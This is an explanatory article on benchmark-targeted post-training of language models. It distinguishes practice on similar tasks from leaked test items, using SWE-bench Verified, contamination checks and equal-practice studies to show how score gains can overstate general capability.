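# Benchmark-targeted post-training and the gap between measured and real-world reasoning gains

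## What benchmark targeting is and how it differs from leaked test questions

Benchmark targeting is training an AI model on tasks that resemble those of a public benchmark, without using the benchmark's own questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare models. Targeting usually raises the model's score, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model has also improved at other work.

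A benchmark score is useful only for inferring how a model will perform on tasks outside the benchmark. For example, a coding benchmark might use 500 old problems with public solutions to estimate how well a model will solve the problems users bring next month. This inference holds only if the benchmark tasks are a fair sample of users' work and the model is no better prepared for them than for new work. The second condition is why machine-learning researchers have long kept test data out of training data. Benchmark targeting follows this rule but can still weaken the inference, because it prepares the model far more for the kind of task in the benchmark than for everything else.

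### How models practise

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which is called pretraining. All later training is post-training. Some of it is fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and a grader (a program, model or person) decides whether each answer counts as correct. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

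Automatic graders make it practical to repeat this many thousands of times. Developers therefore build training environments, each of which combines a task, a workspace and an automatic grader. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes 13,565 environments for models that work through a computer's command line. A stronger model wrote the instructions, the files, the workspace setup and the unit tests, which are short programs that check whether software behaves as required. The model in training made 32 attempts at each task and was rewarded only for the outcome. The training process dropped tasks on which all 32 attempts scored the same, because the algorithm learns from differences between those scores.

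A model trained this way learns programming skill as well as habits that suit the format, such as how long to keep trying and what the tests tend to check. Its later benchmark score reflects both.

### The running example: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as an "issue" on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report faults, and a human programmer has since resolved it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and must edit the code. The edit must then pass two sets of unit tests that the model does not see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other passes before and after a correct repair, and catches damage to the rest of the project.

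To build this version, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original 2023 SWE-bench, with three people on each problem. They threw out 68.3%, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests, and OpenAI drew the 500 from the rest.

SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of problems. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* that 46% of them come from the web framework Django. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 87% are bug fixes, and that reviewers estimated an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about nine in ten of the problems. People nevertheless quote the score as a measure of general coding ability. Shibaev and colleagues cite a blog post that concluded from one model's 67% on SWE-bench that Chinese models were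 "winning". They define general coding capability more broadly, as the shared ability that explains why models good at one programming task tend to be good at others.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, and the research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It is still the easiest benchmark to learn from, because so many people have analysed it in detail.

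### Benchmarking, benchmaxxing and benchleaking

The slang for benchmark targeting is "benchmaxxing". *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by Qin, Liu and colleagues, distinguishes it from ordinary benchmarking and from "benchleaking", or test-item leakage, in which the benchmark's own questions, answers or hidden tests enter the training data. The table follows their distinction and adds a comparable example of a learner driver for each.

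| | What enters training | Evidence that points to it | The learner driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmarking | No test items | Scores hold on fresh or altered tasks | Practises all over town and takes whatever route the examiner picks |
| Benchmaxxing | New tasks of the same kind, but no test items | High scores that do not carry over to altered or freshly written tasks | Spends most lessons on the streets around the test centre |
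| Benchleaking | The test questions, answers or hidden tests | Exact reproduction of test items that the prompt did not contain | Gets the day's route from a friend at the test centre |

Leakage can leave clear traces in what a model writes. Qin, Liu and colleagues took four base models (models straight out of pretraining) and let them keep writing after they had answered a test question. An item counted as leaked only if the model went on to produce the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, including a spelling mistake from the original, while DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong across 20 benchmarks, the Baidu model's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first of the four to last. That correction is harsh, since the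 model could surely have solved some of those items without having seen them in training. The method can also miss leaks, because a model that recites nothing may still have trained on the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats experiments with altered tasks and hidden grading rules, which suggest that both benchmaxxing and benchleaking affect current coding agents.

Researchers disagree about where practice ends and leakage begins. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, count a reworded test item as contamination, but not practice on other examples of the same task. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use a broader definition. They count any training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In one of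 their examples, a test question calls for a function to flatten a nested list, and the training data contains a differently written function that does the same job. They found that every test item in MBPP, a benchmark of such standard programming exercises, had at least one duplicate in the training data of the open model Olmo 3. It may therefore be impossible to practise an elementary type of task at any length without encountering equivalents of the test items.

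### Why checks for copied questions miss targeting

Developers routinely search their training data for benchmark items and delete what they find. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on Nvidia's models, describes a pipeline that compares each post-training sample with the questions of 30 benchmarks, looking for shared runs of words and similar meaning. It removed about 0.09% of the samples. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar comparison between 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 benchmark items.

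These checks look for reused benchmark questions, which targeting doesn't require. Suppose a developer writes ten thousand new bug-fixing tasks for Python projects, each with an issue text and hidden unit tests. The tasks may share no sentences or bugs with SWE-bench Verified. A filter strict enough to remove them would have to remove all Python bug-fixing, a skill the developer has good reason to teach.

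Ivison and colleagues created tasks to train small models for the kind of work found in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They searched for any run of 13 words that their task descriptions shared with the benchmark and found none. Training on those tasks still raised the score of a nine-billion-parameter model from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They report that the gains carry over to some other tasks and set-ups, so part of the nine-point increase is probably real capability, but the overlap check doesn't measure how large that part is.

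Removing leaked items would not remove the advantage of practice either. Palavalli and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 Large on a benchmark's test items and another on the same amount of other material from the same source. After identical fine-tuning, the two often did about equally well. GPT-2 is small and old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. But *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 later models and also found evidence that practice on the task may matter more than leakage.

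The standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed at most 6.5% of reworded duplicates, and training on such duplicates raised scores even on test items that had no duplicate in the training set. Training on merely similar texts gave no such gain, so a similar topic is evidently not enough. However, their main test of this used MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and they had found nothing resembling a MuSR puzzle in the material they searched. The "similar" texts were therefore much less like the benchmark than tasks built to match it would be.

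### The parts of a score gain

When a new model beats an old one on SWE-bench Verified, Shibaev and colleagues point out, no standard method shows why. The cause could be skill that carries over to other coding, skill confined to this family of tasks, tuning to the benchmark's format, contamination or a mixture. Treating the choice of model variant and set-up as a separate cause, and adding mistakes by the grader, gives a rough sum:

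score gain = general capability + practice on the task type + leaked items + selection + grader errors

Everything after the first term is score inflation, the part of a score gain not matched by a gain in general capability. The practice term covers real skill, such as finding the right file in an unfamiliar project and making a small repair. It counts as inflation only because that skill carries over little to other kinds of tasks. A study by Shibaev and colleagues found that most models trained on SWE-bench-style work did not improve at other Django tasks.

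Leaked test questions do contribute to benchmark gains. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports tests in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks.

Selection occurs when a developer tries several versions of a model, or several harnesses, and reports the best result. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts and repeated attempts. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different harness. The maintainers of the SWE-bench site keep a separate "Bash Only" ranking because the main leaderboard mixes very different systems. Chance can also raise the best result. On 500 tasks with a true success rate of 70%, a single run's score has a standard deviation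 of up to about two points, so the best of ten equally able versions could score about three points above their average.

Graders can fail correct answers and pass wrong ones. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier. In one faulty task, the tests call a function by a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Tests can also be too lenient, which is why METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review patches that had passed. A flaw that affects two models equally does not change the difference between their scores, so it adds to the measured gain only when the newer model benefits more from it.

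In an invented example, an older model scores 55% on the 500 tasks and its successor scores 75%, a gain of 20 points, or 100 tasks.

| Part (invented numbers) | Points | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 9 | 45 |
| Practice on the task type | 5 | 25 |
| Leaked items | 2 | 10 |
| Selection of variant or harness | 3 | 15 |
| Grader errors | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 100 |

An investigator could uncover some of this with ordinary checks. Running both models in one harness, with the versions fixed in advance, would shrink the gain to 17 points. Discounting the leaked items would reduce it to 15, and regrading by hand would reduce it to 14. The new model does fix 70 more Python issues than the old one, but only nine of the 14 points come from ability that would also help with other work, such as designing a new feature or using another programming language. Separating those nine points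 from the other five requires results on tasks outside the 500.

Adding the parts is a simplification because they interact. Suppose practice alone would have let the new model solve four of the ten leaked tasks. An investigator who discounts leakage first will attribute 2 points to leakage, while one who discounts practice first will attribute only 1.2. OpenAI describes a real case of such overlap, a Django task whose tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that is not clearly specified in the issue. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a later version of Django while working on the task. Knowledge from training and a defective test both contributed to that success, so any division of the credit between them is arbitrary.

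Practising a task is legitimate in itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call it "not a malpractice", and a company that wants its Python bugs fixed benefits from a model that has fixed thousands of them. The mistake is to read all 20 points as broad ability. How serious that mistake is depends on how many points practice adds to a score, and on whether that number grows from one generation of models to the next. If practice added the same amount to every model's score, it would cancel out in comparisons between models, and the trend would still track ability. But if each generation practises more than the last, scores rise faster than ability, and forecasts that extend the trend will be too high.

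## How public benchmarks shape the tasks models train on

To train a coding model by reinforcement learning, a developer needs thousands of tasks that a program can grade. Public benchmarks already contain such tasks, along with software that sets up each one and checks the result, so developers use them as templates. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) calls the move from test-only benchmarks to large collections of training environments a "major recent trend".

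### Building a training environment

Two open projects show how a benchmark can influence each step. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made about 50,000 bug-fixing tasks and used SWE-bench to test the models they trained. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, by researchers at Alibaba and two Chinese universities, presents TerminalHorizon, a set of cooperating language models that built 1,535 command-line tasks automatically.

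A developer first chooses a repository (a project's code and its history) or a field of work. Yang and colleagues began with the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages, dropped those with fewer than 1,000 stars on GitHub, and removed the 12 projects that SWE-bench uses. But the 128 projects they used were, like those 12, popular, open-source, written in Python and equipped with tests. TerminalHorizon's tasks cover a wider range of work, spanning 25 professional fields, including finance and astronomy. To create them, one model looked for kinds of work that earlier tasks had missed, and another researched them in manuals and fault reports.

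SWE-smith creates bugs in several ways. For example, a language model may rewrite a function or undo a change that programmers once made, or a script may delete a condition. To produce the task statement, a language model reads the bug, one of the tests it breaks and the error output, then writes a fault report in the style of a GitHub issue, including code that reproduces the fault. These synthetic reports seem to be as useful for training as the original ones. In a small experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 7.7% on SWE-bench Verified after training with synthetic reports and 7.8% after training with the originals.

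Developers also copy benchmark task types outside coding. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a guide to building environments, includes a task "in the style of τ²-bench", a customer-service benchmark. A simulated customer wants to return an item, and the model must follow a written policy, look up the order and issue the refund.

The developer then packages the workspace, with its files, software and tools. TerminalHorizon follows the five-part design of the Terminal-Bench paper: an instruction, a workspace, a reference solution, a hidden checker and the settings for running the task. The model has access only to the instruction and the workspace. A shared file format makes it easy to move tasks between testing and training, though a model learns nothing from the format itself. The Centre for Software Excellence's *MindForge* can output a bug-fixing task as a folder that works for either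 purpose, and the company Prime Intellect offers SWE-bench and several training collections through one interface.

Copying the harness probably matters more. Yang and colleagues recorded their training examples in the SWE-agent harness and then ran the benchmark in it. TerminalHorizon did the same with the Terminus 2 harness. In both cases, the model practised with the commands and message format used in the test. Comparing the old and new models in the same harness doesn't cancel this advantage, because only the new model has had the extra practice.

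The tests supply the reward. SWE-smith keeps a bug only if it breaks at least one test that used to pass, and a repair must make the broken tests pass again. SWE-bench grades repairs in much the same way, so the training rewards the same qualities as the benchmark and leaves out the same ones. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026, quote a researcher who pointed out that many solutions may pass the unit tests, but some make better design choices than others.

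Even the standard for judging whether a training task is fair can come from a benchmark. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) collected 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages and used a panel of language models to filter out faulty ones. They validated the panel against human reviewers' judgments of problems in SWE-bench, which are all in Python.

Developers also filter tasks by difficulty to avoid those the model always or never solves. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reached about 70%. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes a narrower filter. A model tried each task four times, and the researchers kept its successful attempts only if it had solved the task once or twice.

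Benchmarks can also be used to gauge how difficult new tasks are. Yang and colleagues trained a model on the difficulty ratings that human reviewers had given 1,699 SWE-bench problems. On a scale from 1 to 9, the model rated the new tasks 5.3 to 5.7, slightly harder than SWE-bench at 5.0. The TerminalHorizon team worried more about tasks that were easier than they looked. They had a separate model attempt each task, and their system then checked whether the task's builders had already done some of the work meant for the model. In a task on calibrating radio-telescope data, for instance, the supplied tools included the numerical fitting, so the system removed those tools and left the fitting to the model.

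Finally, the developer trains the model. Both projects fine-tuned a model on a stronger model's attempts at the tasks, although such tasks also suit reinforcement learning. For TerminalHorizon, a DeepSeek model attempted each task twice, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 of the 3,070 attempts. The fine-tuned model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 46.8% to 60.7%. Its scores on customer-service and mathematics benchmarks also rose, so the benefit extended beyond command-line work.

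Developers can also let a benchmark shape training without imitating its tasks, by using its scores to choose their data. Yang and colleagues trained small models on bugs created by four of their methods and tested each model on SWE-bench Verified. Bugs made by undoing real code changes gave the best score, 9.2%, as they had expected, because those bugs are "most reflective" of SWE-bench. They then collected more training examples from this method and the runner-up, and reported a final score of 40.2% for a larger model on the same 500 problems. The top three methods were within a percentage point of each other, less than the margin of error, so this selection probably added little. A company that ran hundreds of such comparisons could gain much more, and searching for copied text would not reveal it.

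### What an overlap check can find

The TerminalHorizon team compared its training tasks with 3,251 evaluation items from 12 groups of benchmarks. That makes about five million pairs, so software did the first pass. It found no run of 13 words that appeared in both a training task and a benchmark item. It then ranked the pairs by looser measures of similarity. For one of these, let A and B be the sets of five-word phrases in the two texts:

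similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of phrases the texts share, divided by the number of distinct phrases in both combined. The highest value for any pair was 0.006, which would mean three or four shared phrases between two 300-word descriptions.

The researchers took 190 pairs from the top of these rankings and had a language model compare the full descriptions in each pair on their goals, starting conditions, data and constraints. The model classed none of the pairs as contaminated.

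This procedure is good at catching copied questions, light paraphrases and benchmark tasks with the names changed. The researchers' rule deliberately excludes shared tools, terminology and "common work patterns" from what counts as contamination. For example, one of their training tasks is to repair a gateway that fails to deliver encrypted web traffic. If a benchmark contained a different broken gateway, with other files and another fault, the two descriptions might share only a few phrases, and a reviewer who applied the rule correctly would not flag them. But a model that had practised on the first gateway would have a better idea of which logs to read and when to suspect a missing certificate.

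The check covered only the task descriptions, so two differently worded tasks could still have similar workspaces or hidden tests. The language model read only the pairs selected by word overlap, so it could have missed a task that was a thorough rewording of another. The check also didn't cover what Qwen's and DeepSeek's models had learned in earlier training.

### The market for environments

SWE-smith's direct costs were $1,360, or less than three cents a task, and it took about 20 hours of one researcher's time. Commercial tasks are far more expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with contracts often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive use cost four to five times as much. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following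 year.

The sellers include specialised start-ups and older companies that used to supply human-labelled data. Some use benchmarks to describe their products. Huzzle, for example, advertises coding environments "graded against SWE-bench" and computer-use environments "Benchmarked on OSWorld", a test of operating a desktop computer. Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the best makers of training tasks are probably the people who create widely used benchmarks.

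In *RL Environments are Worthless*, Chakra Labs, which sells such environments, compares a benchmark to the SAT, the American college entrance test, and an environment to a book of practice questions. The company argues that practice also teaches skills, such as algebra, that are useful outside the exam. It advises making training tasks resemble what users will do, and gives the example of a student who practises on obscure poetry for a test that contains prose. But this example is about matching the test, which is the same as matching users' needs only if the test is a fair sample of their work.

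Benchmarks drive only part of the demand for training environments. Barber and Denain report rapid growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder had seen coding environments shift from simple SWE-bench-style tasks to a realistic workplace with a project tracker and a code editor.

### Why developers aim at benchmarks

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever described why benchmarks influence what developers train models on. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, said developers hardly need to choose data for pretraining because they want all of it. In reinforcement learning, they have to choose because they could build an enormous variety of environments. He said they want good scores when the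 model is released, so they ask what training would help raise them. Sutskever thought this happened "inadvertently".

Models at the time did very well on hard tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. One explanation was that developers chose training tasks with public benchmarks in mind and that models generalise poorly. Both parts are necessary, because the choice of tasks would matter much less if skills carried over freely to other work.

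Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that models resemble an extreme version of the first. The second student had more ability to begin with, which Sutskever called the "it" factor, so the comparison doesn't show that practice does harm. It does show why the same score is weaker evidence of ability after more practice, and why a score is hard to interpret when nobody outside the company that trained the model knows how much practice it had.

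Sutskever presented much of this as hearsay and conjecture, and suggested another possible cause, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, was more definite in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, writing that teams at AI companies "inevitably construct environments adjacent to" benchmarks. His reason is that benchmarks and reinforcement learning both need answers that can be checked automatically. Developers can therefore base training tasks on almost any benchmark.

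Researchers who publish their methods are open about how benchmarks shape their work. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) credits "SWE-style data" with raising a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22% to 64%. *SERA* (2026) acknowledges that other benchmarks are more comprehensive, but uses SWE-bench because it allows comparison with more models and methods. Teams may need a good score on a benchmark they know is narrow to show that their method works.

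### Which benchmarks appear at launch

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in announcements of 139 model releases during 2025. They found 231 benchmarks. To stop companies with many releases from dominating the ranking, they scored each benchmark's popularity as

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

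The table shows some of the leading benchmarks. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download.

| Benchmark | Content | Rank overall | Rank among closed models | Rank among open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level science questions | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 3 | 14 | 1 |
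| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixes in Python projects | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written academic questions | 9 | 6 | 10 |

AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. Most benchmarks were far less common, with 63.2% used by only one developer and 38.5% appearing in a single release. Common and rare benchmarks probably create different incentives. A developer can test a model on many rare benchmarks and announce the best results without training for them. Training for a benchmark that most rivals report is more worthwhile, because a missing score would be conspicuous.

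Over the course of 2025, announcements featured mathematics, coding and general reasoning less often, and tests of agent skills, such as planning and using several tools, more often. All 12 of the strategic-planning benchmarks in the study dated from that year. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described a similar shift in training and thought mathematics "might be shrinking" as demand for office tasks grew. But customer demand could explain both changes, so the timing doesn't show that new benchmarks caused the new training.

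Developers increasingly write the tests themselves. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had fully or partly created and then used on its own models, and more than half dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. A developer that designs a benchmark knows the format before its rivals do, so it can start training for that format earlier, even if it keeps the test items out of its training data.

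Known faults seem to do little to reduce a benchmark's appeal. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in launch announcements came after that estimate. Developers also presented scores inconsistently. Only 53.7% of the announcements that featured LiveCodeBench described it as a coding benchmark. Some called it a test of reasoning, which invites readers to draw broader conclusions from practice at programming problems.

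### What private tests can settle

However, leading closed-model companies arguably don't rely on public benchmark scores to judge their own models. They can use internal tests that rivals and environment sellers have never seen, and customers would soon notice a model that was good only at benchmarks. Baack and colleagues doubt that the benchmarks in companies' announcements represent their full internal test suites. Some developers also have user data, which is a better guide to real work than any public test. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a code editor, can build training tasks from such data.

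Private tests may well keep a company from overestimating its models, but they don't correct the scores it publishes. A company could know from internal results that better general ability explains only five points of a 15-point gain on a public benchmark, and still announce all 15. Internal tests can also become targets if the teams that choose the training tasks see the results often enough.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Companies increasingly build environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Even companies that sell environments often don't know how customers use them. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used them for reinforcement learning and how much for generating examples for models to imitate. Without a closed company's training tasks, independent researchers can't run even the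 limited overlap check that the TerminalHorizon team ran on its own data, so they have to work from the behaviour of the finished models.

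## Measuring how much of a score comes from practice on the task type

Researchers can't subtract the benefit of practice from a model's score if they don't know what the model has practised. In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model the same large amount of practice and then compared the scores again. They liken this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, so the organisers let everyone train that way.

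### Old and new models after equal practice

The researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023. From about then, developers' technical reports describe mixing question-and-answer material into pretraining, or choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. The two main tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has multi-step maths word problems.

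Models that use more computing power in training usually score higher, so the researchers compared old and new models at equal compute. They estimated it as

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. By this formula, Llama 2 70B, with 2 trillion training tokens, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion, needed similar amounts (about 8.4 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³ operations). The researchers then fitted this equation to the models' scores on each benchmark:

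A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy, from 0 to 1.
- C is its pretraining compute.
- cₑ is the level of log C below which models do no better than guessing.
- α is the rise in accuracy for each unit of log C above that level.
- N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones.
- θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 for questions with four options.
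- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

When a newer and an older model have the same compute, their α and r terms are identical, so the expected difference between them is θ. At this stage θ includes every advantage of the newer models, whether from better training methods, more practice or leaked questions.

Next, the researchers gave every model equal practice. For MMLU, they fine-tuned the models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 maths examples from two public collections. They then retested all the models and estimated θ again. The table shows the results, along with those of two further experiments.

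| Comparison at equal compute | Lead before equal practice (points) | Difference after, in either direction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without added practice, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without added practice, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, ARC Challenge as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
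| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining differences was statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning than newer ones, as expected if the newer models had already had similar training.

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same practice material, which gave the copies a lead over the originals about as large as the newer models had. They then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, and the lead disappeared. The adjustment can therefore remove an advantage known to come from practice.

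The last two rows help to separate practice from leakage. ARC Challenge contains school science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense. In the standard version of both, the prompt doesn't list the answer options, and the testing software checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice. The reverse experiment fits this explanation, because the newer models' lead on MMLU fell to less than a point when the researchers removed the list of options.

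### How much the vanished lead proves

The results are strong evidence that unequal practice produced most of the newer models' lead over older models at equal compute on these two benchmarks. A newer model with ten times the compute of an older one should still score higher after the adjustment. Newer models were also cheaper to use. For example, Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with about a ninth of the parameters.

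On MMLU, the vanished lead looks like test technique, which is of little use outside multiple-choice tests. On GSM8K, its meaning is less clear, because 600,000 maths examples can teach maths as well as answer format. If an older model catches up by learning maths, the newer model's original lead was partly real skill, which would have benefited users who never fine-tune a model. The equation can't distinguish learning maths from learning the format.

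The estimates for GSM8K are also less precise than the half-point difference makes them look. In a related analysis, the researchers estimated that the part of the newer models' lead that did not come from practice was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K result is compatible with a real advantage of up to about six points.

The method depends on fine-tuning being long enough that further practice would make no difference. Otherwise, models with a head start would keep some of it. The older models caught up, which suggests the fine-tuning was long enough. Fine-tuning could also have lowered the newer models' scores. Several of them, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, got worse under the standard settings, so the researchers used a lower learning rate, which makes smaller changes to the model at each step. As a check, they searched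 for the best learning rate on MMLU for every newer model but did not do this for the older ones. The newer models went from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead.

The findings also held for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, and they held when the researchers moved the dividing date by two months in either direction. But all these models date from 2024 or earlier, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

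### Rankings after equal practice

A benchmark could overstate every model's ability and still rank the models correctly. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, examined whether different benchmarks rank models the same way. They tested 61 open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning each model on training questions for that benchmark, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models.

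They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after equal practice, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two typical benchmarks ranked two models in opposite orders 24% of the time before the practice and 12% after it. Even benchmarks on the same subject had often ranked models differently. The average τ between the two maths benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Zhang (2026) points out in a blog post that a company that chooses a model by its MMLU score may pick a different one from a company that uses ARC Challenge.

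The order of the models seems to reflect something they had before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning probably did not create this agreement by making them more alike. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which was too recent for any of them to have trained on. Among base models, the ranking on this task before fine-tuning agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78.

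Some of the agreement comes from the choice of models and benchmarks. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the largest would outscore the smallest on almost any test. That can't explain the rise from 0.52 to 0.76, since the models were the same both times, but agreement may be lower among models of similar strength. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. Most of the remaining 24 were multiple-choice tests, and none involved long coding tasks.

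Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both studies, is a prominent critic of benchmarks who also defends them. Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, summarises his view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), explains the phrase by saying that statistical theory required researchers to lock test sets away, but they put them on the internet and competed for better numbers, and the field advanced anyway. The book's abstract also acknowledges that competition encourages gaming and that test scores give "a skewed picture of model capabilities".

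Such flawed tests could still be useful for ranking models. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier research on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Small changes to the test images could alter scores considerably, but the better models usually stayed ahead, even on other image benchmarks. Researchers in that period normally trained every model on the benchmark's own training set, so preparation was roughly equal. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so one model can overtake another simply because it was trained more for the test. Zhang and colleagues therefore think rankings can remain meaningful when scores do not, but only if the language models are equally prepared. The models ranked in launch announcements have not been equally prepared.

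Zhang and colleagues say they measure a model's potential rather than its performance as released. Potential is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work, but someone who will use the model as released also needs the ordinary score. Even correct rankings are of limited help in measuring progress, because a new model ranks above an old one whether its general capability has risen by nine points or by 20.

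### Equal practice for reasoning models

Fine-tuning on worked examples is a poor way to equalise models that reason at length, because the result depends heavily on the examples. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection used.

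They therefore designed a form of practice that uses almost no outside data. In the first stage, the model practises by reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer. In the second, it practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It makes 32 attempts at each question and is rewarded for those that match the most common answer.

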